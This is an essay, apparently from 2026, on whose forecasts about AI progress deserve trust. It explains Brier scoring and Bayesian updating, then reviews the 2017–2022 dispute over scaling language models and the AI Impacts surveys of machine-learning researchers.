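# Whose forecasts about advanced AI deserve weight, and why credentials misled

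## What counts as a good forecast, and why it is hard to tell whose AI forecasts to trust

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do particular things, and what will follow. Researchers make these forecasts in surveys, company leaders make them in interviews, and governments use them in planning. Nobody can check a forecast before its date arrives, so readers often judge it by who made it. They usually rely on credentials, which are signs of standing in a field, such as a degree, publications, a post or a prize.

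A recent case from mathematics counts against that guide. In late 2024, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* surveyed people who had published at top AI venues. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute singled out in 2000.

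AI solved one of them in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) contains a proof that, under the standard equations of fluid motion, a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. A group of roughly 10,000 AI agents found the argument about 88 hours after OpenAI set the first agents to work. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a nineteenth-century conjecture about the prime numbers and is also on the Clay list. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted all of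 it. The wait was less than two years, compared with the roughly thirty implied by the surveyed researchers' median forecast.

Those researchers were domain experts, people who work professionally on the subject of the forecast. Their large miss raises the question of whose forecasts about AI deserve trust now, and whether anyone could have identified those people beforehand. One miss is not enough reason to turn to outsiders, people who forecast AI without research standing in machine learning. Experts have also predicted progress too early. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, and it had still not done so when Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. Someone who always predicted faster progress than the experts did would have been more accurate on mathematics but less accurate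 on Angry Birds.

A researcher who gives even odds to a solution by 2054 may still give 2026 a 5% chance, and things with a 5% chance do happen. We need many forecasts and a fair way of scoring them to tell an unlucky forecaster from a bad one.

### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a criterion for deciding whether the event happened, and a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a forecast with all three. A group of experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems used to score AI systems). Even this forecast's date is ambiguous, because "by 2027" could mean by the first day of that year or by the last.

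Most predictions are much looser. In May 2026 an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician bet that progress was not about to plateau and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. The Navier–Stokes proof came four months later, so the bet looks excellent, but it still can't be scored numerically. It gave no date for "soon", no count for "many", and no stakes from which to infer a probability. If progress had stalled, the mathematician could have kept defending the same prediction for years.

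Even formal surveys can use criteria that are hard to check. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when various tasks would become "feasible" for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could manage the task in under a year if it chose to. A public success would show that a task is feasible, but hardly anything could show that it isn't, because people outside a lab rarely know what it could have done had it tried.

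A question's wording can also change what its answers mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a three-year panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. One question asked panellists, in effect, to predict how people would later judge the state of AI, rather than to estimate how likely each state was. The institute revised its write-up after readers objected that the answers were not plain probabilities.

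### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance and about seventy happen, that person is well calibrated at 70%.

Good calibration can come cheap. Suppose half the questions on some list turn out yes. A person who answers 50% to every one of them is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. A useful score must also give credit for telling the likely events from the unlikely ones, and the Brier score does both jobs in one number. For each question, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between that and the stated probability, and square it. The Brier score is the average of those squares:

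Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight gives 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer every time gives 1, and a constant 50% gives 0.25.

Take two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, who each answer three questions about what AI will do by the end of the year.

| Question | Outcome | Ada says | Ben says | Ada's squared gap | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
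| Will an AI system pass 80% on a certain maths benchmark? | Yes (1) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Will an AI system win a certain programming contest? | Yes (1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Will a robot fold laundry as fast as a person in a public test? | No (0) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Ada predicted both breakthroughs more confidently than Ben did, but Ben still has the better score because her one confident miss, on the robot, outweighed her advantage on the breakthroughs. Without the robot question, Ada would have the better score, 0.025 to Ben's 0.205, so anyone who remembers only the breakthroughs will think she is far superior. A track record therefore has to cover all of a person's resolved questions (those whose outcomes are known), including the misses.

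The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and announces q. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected penalty is smallest when q equals p, and she does best by announcing what she believes. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, a person who believed 70% would minimise her expected penalty by announcing 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

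Three questions are too few to show whether Ada or Ben is the better forecaster. If the robot had succeeded, Ada would have scored about 0.05 and Ben 0.35. Real AI forecasters often have too few resolved forecasts to judge them by, too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Long-range forecasts make the shortage worse, because a forecast that something will happen by 2050 can't be scored until then unless the event comes early.

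Brier scores are also hard to compare across different sets of questions. Someone who answers only easy questions can get a good score without much skill. A comparison is fair only if the forecasters answered the same questions at about the same time, with the same news available.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The Brier score can hide large differences between forecasts when both are close to 0% or both are close to 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.980 and 0.9998, which are nearly equal, even though the first forecaster thought the event was 100 times more likely. That factor of 100 is the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts, and it matters a good deal when forecasting surprising events.

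Likelihood ratios also show how far a record should move a reader who already had an opinion about whom to trust. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are what the reader believed before the evidence, and posterior odds are what the reader should believe after it. Say a reader starts out four times as confident in Ben's general picture of AI as in Ada's, perhaps because Ben has the credentials. The prior odds on Ada are 1 to 4, or 20%. Now an AI system does something to which Ada had given a 60% chance and Ben 10%. The likelihood ratio is 6 in Ada's favour, so the posterior odds are 6 to 4, and the reader should now give Ada's picture 60%. Had the thing not happened, the ratio would have been 40% to 90%, or 4/9. The odds would then have dropped to 1 to 9, and Ada to 10%. (The sum assumes that one of the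 two pictures is right, which may be generous to both.)

The ratios from several questions multiply, provided the outcomes do not depend on a common cause. For the three questions in the table, the product is 1.5 × 1.6 × 0.375 = 0.9, so a reader should shift their trust only slightly towards Ben.

People whose initial views are far apart can still disagree after looking at the same record. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 100 against Ada would reach only 6 to 100 after the evidence that took the other reader to 60%. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, describes the scientific process as a way around this, because researchers pile up evidence until it overwhelms everybody's priors. This is slow. Her example is Svante Arrhenius, who estimated global warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, by her reckoning about eighty years before anything like a consensus. His case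 shows that one person can be right long before a field agrees, but it is less help in deciding, at the time, which lone forecaster to believe.

### Technical knowledge, forecasting skill and judgement of risk

Arguments about whom to trust on AI often treat three abilities as one: knowing how AI works, predicting its progress, and judging its dangers.

Technical knowledge means knowing how the systems work and how to build them. Much of it now concerns language models, programs that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Once trained, they can answer questions, write code or prove theorems. A person can know a great deal about training these models and have no settled view about what they will be able to do in five years.

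Predicting AI progress takes more than technical knowledge. Scaling, which means improving AI mainly by using more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is a large issue. How far it will go depends partly on engineering and partly on money, chips and electricity. Forecasters also benefit from practice at turning a vague sense of likelihood into a number and later checking how wrong it was. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own survey respondents, whom they call "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Alexander adds that many people in such surveys had built vision programs or robot arms, and may never have thought about human-level AI in the terms the questions used. Technical knowledge can still help, because someone who understands why a method fails may see sooner than others that a fix is close, but we can judge how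 much it helps only from forecasters' records.

Judging danger is further removed still. It depends partly on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and partly on what companies and governments do with systems that are not quite reliable. Forecasts of danger are also hard to score. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, but he gives no date. If that happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio would favour a rival who had said 1% by only 99 to 50, or about 2 to 1, which would not settle their disagreement.

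Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both the timing and the risks of advanced AI. Language models drafted most of this RAND text under human direction, so the observation is better read as a summary of the field than as a new finding. If the observation is right, these judgements depend heavily on something that is not technical knowledge and that a credential in machine learning does not certify.

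Five groups of people have left dated forecasts about AI that a reader can check:

- the researchers and critics who argued between 2017 and 2022 over whether scaling language models would keep paying off
- the published AI researchers who answered surveys between 2016 and 2024
- superforecasters, people picked out by their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments (mostly on geopolitics), and the domain experts who forecast alongside them
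- forecasters from the AI safety community, whose members work on preventing harm from advanced AI
- famous researchers, company leaders and public critics

The groups overlap, and they seldom answered the same questions. Survey respondents and tournament players mostly gave dates and probabilities, which anyone can score. Much of the argument over scaling and most predictions by famous people were in prose, so a judge has to decide what words like "soon" meant before scoring them.

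## The dispute over scaling language models, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, AI researchers argued over whether language models would keep improving if companies simply made them larger. Today's leading systems descend from the models that companies scaled up in those years, so the dispute is an early test of who foresaw today's AI. Dated texts show that most experts did not foresee it, but nearly everyone who did so early was also an expert. The popular story that outsiders saw it coming and experts missed it is therefore only partly right.

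### Early arguments for more computing power

The oldest argument was about hardware. In 1998 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that AI research had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years because computers were too weak. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, Moravec thought that fast enough supercomputers would exist early but their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations, so AI would have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was fast enough. He expected machines at that price to match something between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s, and a person in the 2020s.

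His dates look right, but the mechanism he proposed was only half right. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the boom in deep learning (the training of large neural networks), on two graphics cards with a list price of about $500 each. But rather than wait for the price of computing power to fall, OpenAI spent around $5 million, by Gwern's estimate, to train GPT-3, the language model it announced in May 2020.

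In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton turned a similar observation into a rule about research. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it when it succeeds. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods with human knowledge built in, "and by a large margin". He argued that researchers keep missing this because they plan as if their computing power were fixed. It nearly is during a single project, so adding human expertise is the obvious way to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period, computing gets far cheaper and the general methods do better. The essay gives no dates or probabilities, so it is more a good argument than a forecast.

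Six days later Brooks (2019), another roboticist, replied in *A Better Lesson* that machine learning still relied on human ingenuity. For example, people had designed image-recognition networks around the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture.

Some of the firmest believers ran AI laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, said in 2019 that a neural network with enough computing power and data "will do amazing things". Dario Amodei, a research leader at OpenAI, had co-written a 2018 analysis of how fast the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing. Gwern also counts Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, among the few early believers. But he describes DeepMind as more cautious, with researchers who expected to have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one and to scale each part only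 once they had it.

### A formula for prediction error

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published an early paper on scaling in 2017, but the best-known result came from OpenAI. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

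They found that, with enough training text, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N like this:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is about 8.8 × 10^13

A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. To see what it implies, make the model ten times larger:

L(10N) / L(N) = 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84

Multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the loss by about 16%, and doubling them cuts it by about 5%. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

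The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2. A model with that loss typically gives the right next token a probability of about 10%. At GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 1.60, which corresponds to a probability of about 20%.

That second figure assumes unlimited text. Kaplan and colleagues also gave a version of the formula that includes the amount of training data, and it yields 1.73 for GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. Gwern derives the same figure for GPT-3 from the trend OpenAI later published. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since the two sets of models were trained on different collections of text. Still, a curve fitted to small models had predicted the error of a model more than a hundred times larger.

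The same formula implied the diminishing returns that people later complained about, since each further 16% cut in the loss requires ten times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that the trend must flatten at some point, because the loss can't reach zero.

### Why a falling loss did not settle which abilities would appear

Gwern explains why one might expect a model to become intelligent as it gets better at predicting words. The model first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. The remaining errors are harder to eliminate. Knowing something about the world helps a model predict what happens to ice cream in a freezer, or keep track of which character in a story has died. A model that predicted text as well as a person does would therefore need to know much of what a person knows.

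Gwern writes that he had long found this argument logical but unconvincing. He thought there might not be enough text, the models might need to be impossibly large, or they might keep learning surface facts without ever learning to reason.

The loss could not settle the matter because it is an average over all text, so rare skills barely affect it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that gives the right answer a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6 on that token, and a model that gives it a 99% chance has a loss of 0.01. Going from nearly always wrong to nearly always right on sums therefore lowers the average by less than 0.0005, which is too little to notice when the overall loss is 1.73.

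GPT-3 could do things that GPT-2 mostly could not, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, even though its loss was only about a quarter lower. Gwern's essay puts the drop at about half, but it appears to compare a GPT-2 figure in bits with a GPT-3 figure in nats, a larger unit. Gwern writes that he knows of no one who had predicted, with numbers, that such abilities would appear at that size.

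One forecaster took a more direct approach in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which takes OpenAI's results for eight model sizes on several benchmarks and extends them to larger models. It states that these scores can't be derived from the scaling laws for loss. This method at least extrapolates the quantity people care about, but it has its own weakness, which the MATH benchmark exposed in 2022.

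### The doubters' arguments

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning. In October 2020, just after the medical AI firm Nabla had tested GPT-3 and found it unfit for healthcare, he posted that the model was "not very good" at answering questions, according to The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020). In the same post, he compared building intelligent machines by scaling up language models to trying to reach the Moon in high-altitude aeroplanes. He wrote that you might set altitude records, but that reaching the Moon "will require a completely different approach", according to the news site Futurism.

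The logic is sound, since a pilot who keeps breaking altitude records may be no nearer to having a rocket, and a language model's loss can keep falling whether or not the larger goal is achieved. In *AI and the limits of language*, published in August 2022, the philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun added a reason to expect failure. They argued that much of what people know is not in words, so a system trained on language alone would never come near human understanding, however long it was trained. Neither text includes a date or a test, so a reader in 2022 could not have said what a language model would have to do to prove LeCun wrong.

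Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, made the fullest case against scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so the measure that was improving was the wrong one. He compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the trend in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably slowed. He also pointed to models larger than GPT-3, built by researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere, whose gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense were beginning to falter.

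Marcus could also point to vivid failures of deep learning. He and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, a program built on hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one. Marcus wanted hybrids that combine neural networks with symbols, the explicit codes and rules of ordinary software.

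All this was real evidence in March 2022. But Marcus's argument was weak where it used the mistakes of existing models to predict those of larger or better-trained ones, and he gave no date by which the wall should be apparent.

Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, argued that limits on resources might stop scaled-up models before they came near understanding. This was a reasonable worry for anyone looking at a power law, and whether it came true depended partly on how much money people were willing to spend.

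### What language researchers believed in 2022

LeCun and Marcus were famous, so their views may not have been typical. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured opinion across natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, with no neutral option, and then predicted what share of the field would agree. Of the 480 people who finished, 327 had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and the published results cover only those 327.

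Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents had predicted, on average, that 47% would agree, the largest gap between actual and predicted opinion in the survey.

Respondents could expect enormous gains from scaling and still reject the statement that 17% accepted, because it covered "any important" problem. A larger share, 57%, agreed with the milder statement that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The respondents' views on what else the field would need are more informative. Half thought explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, 51% said the same of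 strong assumptions designed in by experts, and over 72% said the field focused too much on scale. Sutton had warned against these views three years earlier, and the systems that have succeeded since have mostly done without such hand-built parts.

The sample covered about 5% of eligible researchers. It leaned towards Americans and Twitter users, and 73% of respondents worked in academia, where few people could train a model the size of GPT-3. A survey limited to OpenAI's staff would surely have produced different results.

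The gap between 17% and 47% matters to anyone who wants to defer to experts. Experts in 2022 were not evenly split on strong scaling claims, but they did not know this themselves, and a reader who followed the field's public conversation might have concluded that they were.

### How far "outsiders saw it" is true

The table sorts the people in the dispute by their standing in machine learning at the time.

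| Person | Standing at the time | Dated position |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Insider in AI, as a roboticist | 1998: progress depends on cheap hardware, with human-level computing power in the 2020s |
| Sutton | Insider | March 2019: methods that exploit computing power win |
| Sutskever, Amodei | Insiders, at OpenAI | 2018–2020: large networks with enough data and computing power will keep improving |
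| Kaplan | Physicist working with OpenAI | January 2020: formula for loss |
| Gwern | Outsider | May 2020: GPT-3 makes the scaling hypothesis credible |
| Brooks | Insider in AI, as a roboticist | March 2019: human design still matters |
| LeCun | Insider | October 2020: scaling language models will not produce intelligent machines |
| Marcus | Cognitive scientist, outside the deep learning mainstream | March 2022: scaling may already be reaching its limits |

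Branwen is the only early believer in the table who is clearly an outsider, and he came to the view late. He dates *The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) to 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper. He writes that he was "highly skeptical" of scaling's advocates when he first took an interest in AI, and that GPT-3 surprised him. He had expected OpenAI to stop nearer 100 billion parameters, and had thought the curves were starting to bend. The believers he praises are Moravec, Sutskever, Legg, Amodei and Jürgen Schmidhuber, all AI researchers. He kept editing the essay, adding events from October 2020 and later, so readers can't treat every line as a forecast made in May.

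Gwern responded well to a surprising result. He admitted that he had been wrong and worked out what else would follow, while many researchers with more training were dismissing the same result. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, he suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden jump, which looks excellent after the proofs of 2026. He also predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and he has since marked that forecast as his "most important wrong prediction".

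Other outsiders looked at the same models and drew the opposite conclusion. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It also predicted that they would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of it. Few people who praise outsiders now remember posts like this one.

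Closeness to the experiments predicted early belief in scaling better than credentials did. The people at OpenAI had watched loss fall as they added computing power. But closeness can't fully explain it, because LeCun also ran a large laboratory and had as much access to such results as almost anyone.

### The MATH benchmark and the wrong variable

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) gave a numerical extrapolation, which was better than the purely verbal arguments almost everyone else in the dispute offered. MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. On a sample of twenty problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on the benchmark.

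Increasing model size barely improved scores on the MATH benchmark. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one fifteen times larger scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model would need about 26 more tenfold increases to reach 40%, or roughly 10^35 parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this figure and called it impractical, since GPT-3 had fewer than 2 × 10^11. They concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

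In June 2022, fifteen months later, a Google model called Minerva scored about 50%. Its largest version had 540 billion parameters, and the MATH trend gives about 10% for a model of that size. Skilled forecasters in a contest on the same benchmark also guessed far too low a score, as the blog Planned Obsolescence recounts.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by taking a model trained on general text and training it further on technical material. Minerva wrote out its working before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), and the Google team had it attempt each problem many times, then chose among the answers. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) credits much of Minerva's gain to these last two methods.

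Hendrycks and colleagues had already seen hints of this. Extra training on mathematics exercises helped a small model about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters. But having GPT-2 write out its working before answering lowered its score from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake made the later steps wrong too, and noted that written working might help once models became more reliable.

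A model that fails most long problems may need only a moderate improvement in its accuracy on each step to solve most of them. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets the whole solution right about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to about 60%.

Their forecast was conditional on existing trends, and they were right that progress would need more than size. Their mistake was to extrapolate accuracy from parameter count when training data and ways of using the model could also change. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists a score of 84.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same number as the GPT-2 model that had scored 6.9%. Some of that gain may reflect problems and solutions leaking into training data, since the benchmark had been public for four years, but leakage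 would have to be extreme to account for most of it.

### Four claims within the scaling debate, judged in 2026

People on both sides said "scaling works" or "scaling won't work" when they were arguing about at least four different claims:

- loss falls predictably as models grow
- useful abilities follow from lower loss
- somebody will pay for the larger models
- no new ideas are needed

The claim that loss falls predictably with scale has held up best, with a correction. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra computing power into model size, so that a developer with ten times the computing power would make the model about five times larger and use less than twice the data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working with a model called Chinchilla found that size and data should grow about equally. Many of the largest models of the time had therefore been trained on too little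 text. Loss still declined smoothly with scale, but it is harder to say how far that decline now extends, because the leading companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models.

The enthusiasts were right that language models' abilities would grow, but they mostly could not say what would arrive when. Olympiad-level problems would have been far too hard for GPT-3. *MathNet* (2026), a benchmark of more than 30,000 such problems, reported in April that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 69.3%, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs followed within the year. LeCun has not changed his mind. He told an audience in April that language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His claim is still open, since it was about reaching human-like intelligence and had no date.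 But language models' achievements now include two Millennium Prize problems, and anyone who relied on his 2020 post to predict what the models would be useful for did badly.

Moravec had assumed that AI would have to wait for cheap machines, and Moore had worried about limits on resources. Gwern thought that companies could afford much larger models but probably wouldn't build them. He had been right about neural networks, but that gave him little help in predicting investors. In 2020 he wrote that GPT-3, which had cost a few million dollars, was unlikely to persuade many organisations to change their research philosophy, let alone to start an arms race. Investment in AI infrastructure in 2026 is on track for $650–700 billion, as the former journalist Matthews notes in *The AI people have been right a lot*. That total includes data centres that serve customers as well as those that train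 models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the cost of GPT-3, but spending has clearly risen.

The claim that no new ideas were needed was wrong in its strong form. Training models only to predict text was not enough, and the largest recent gains in mathematics came with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A developer gives a model problems with checkable answers, lets it write out long attempts, and rewards the attempts that end correctly. The model learns to try an approach, detect an error and start again. It can then use more computing power on a hard question by working on it for longer, which the original scaling laws did not cover.

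The small model that scored 84.9% shows how much this can add, but much of its skill came from a larger model. It started as a model already specialised in mathematics, which scored 51.7% on the same problems. It improved by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, a far larger model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. When researchers then applied further reinforcement learning directly to the small model, two attempts scored 84.7% and 86.6%, hardly different from before.

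So the 83% of language researchers who denied that existing techniques would be enough were arguably right, though the case that they knew what was missing is weaker. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are general methods that turn computing power into better answers, the kind of method Sutton expected to win. They look little like the linguistic structure that half of the respondents thought necessary.

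Marcus has since said the key claim of his 2022 essay was that "pure scaling", meaning more data and computing power for the same kind of model, would not lead to artificial general intelligence. He has a good case on that narrower claim. The essay also said that deep learning would turn out to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. That prediction looks much worse, although his idea of combining deep learning with symbolic rules deserves some credit. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, whose checker follows exactly the kind of explicit symbolic rules he wanted AI to use. But the checker is a separate program, and a language model worked out the mathematics.

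## Surveys of published AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI covers a broader group of researchers than the public debate over scaling, whose participants chose to speak and many of whom were famous. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times since 2016 with nearly the same questions. The 2016 respondents look like good forecasters and the 2022 respondents look like bad ones, though both groups had the same credential.

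### How the survey works

In 2016 and 2022 the organisers invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added four venues and wrote to about 20,000 people. They received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022, according to Alexander, and 15% in 2023.

The organisers ask about timing in two ways. Half of the respondents give the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Each person gets the same form of question throughout.

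The organisers then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%. A headline date from the survey is therefore calculated, and perhaps no respondent gave it. Averaging the years directly would give too much weight to a few extreme answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from 2023 on how long it would be before machines had an even chance of being able to do every occupation. The median was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because some people had typed in enormous numbers.

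### Whether the sample is biased

Most of the people invited did not respond, so critics suspect that those who did were unusually interested in advanced AI or worried about it. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that participants were paid, which should have drawn in some people without strong feelings about it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so at most roughly that share came from the AI safety community. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer on extinction as everyone else.

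The 15% response rate is higher than the roughly 10% that would be expected for an invitation list this long, based on an analysis of 199 surveys that Grace cites. Another large survey of AI researchers, which recruited in a similar way, got 4%.

Grace and colleagues also compared people who responded with people who did not, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. But people who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others. Correcting for their lower response rate would bring the forecast date forward by about a year at most, even if half of everyone invited had studied in Asia.

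These replies are fairly convincing, and the biases they don't rule out are small compared with the effects of wording described below. But even a perfectly representative sample of conference authors would consist mostly of people who had never trained a very large language model. The people who had were often the first to believe in scaling, and their answers would have very little effect on the overall results.

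### The dates for human-level machines

The survey's best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the organisers define as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second question is about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

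| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier. It moved another 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The organisers had also widened the pool from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. Quoting only the median leaves out the 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

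The respondents' forecast for when machines would do everything changed by 13 years, but for the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both rounds, the expected date came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved back. If the 13-year jump reflected a field correcting itself, the forecasts for at least some of those tasks should have changed substantially too.

The gap between the two columns is even stranger. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. In 2023 respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents asked about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science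 would continue without major disruption. Some may also have considered adoption despite the instructions. These factors could shift an estimate slightly, but a 69-year gap suggests that respondents had not formed much of an estimate in the first place.

Asking for a probability instead of a year also changed the answer. In 2023, respondents asked for years gave a median of 20 years until an even chance of HLMI. Those asked for probabilities put the chance within 20 years at 30%, and did not reach 50% until 40 years. The 2016 survey had a similar gap. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, cites the organisers' own example, in which respondents said 40 years when asked when HLMI would have an even chance, but 30% when asked for its chance within 40 years. But when Levermore checked ten of the specific milestones, asking for probabilities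 gave later forecasts for only five, earlier ones for two and the same for three.

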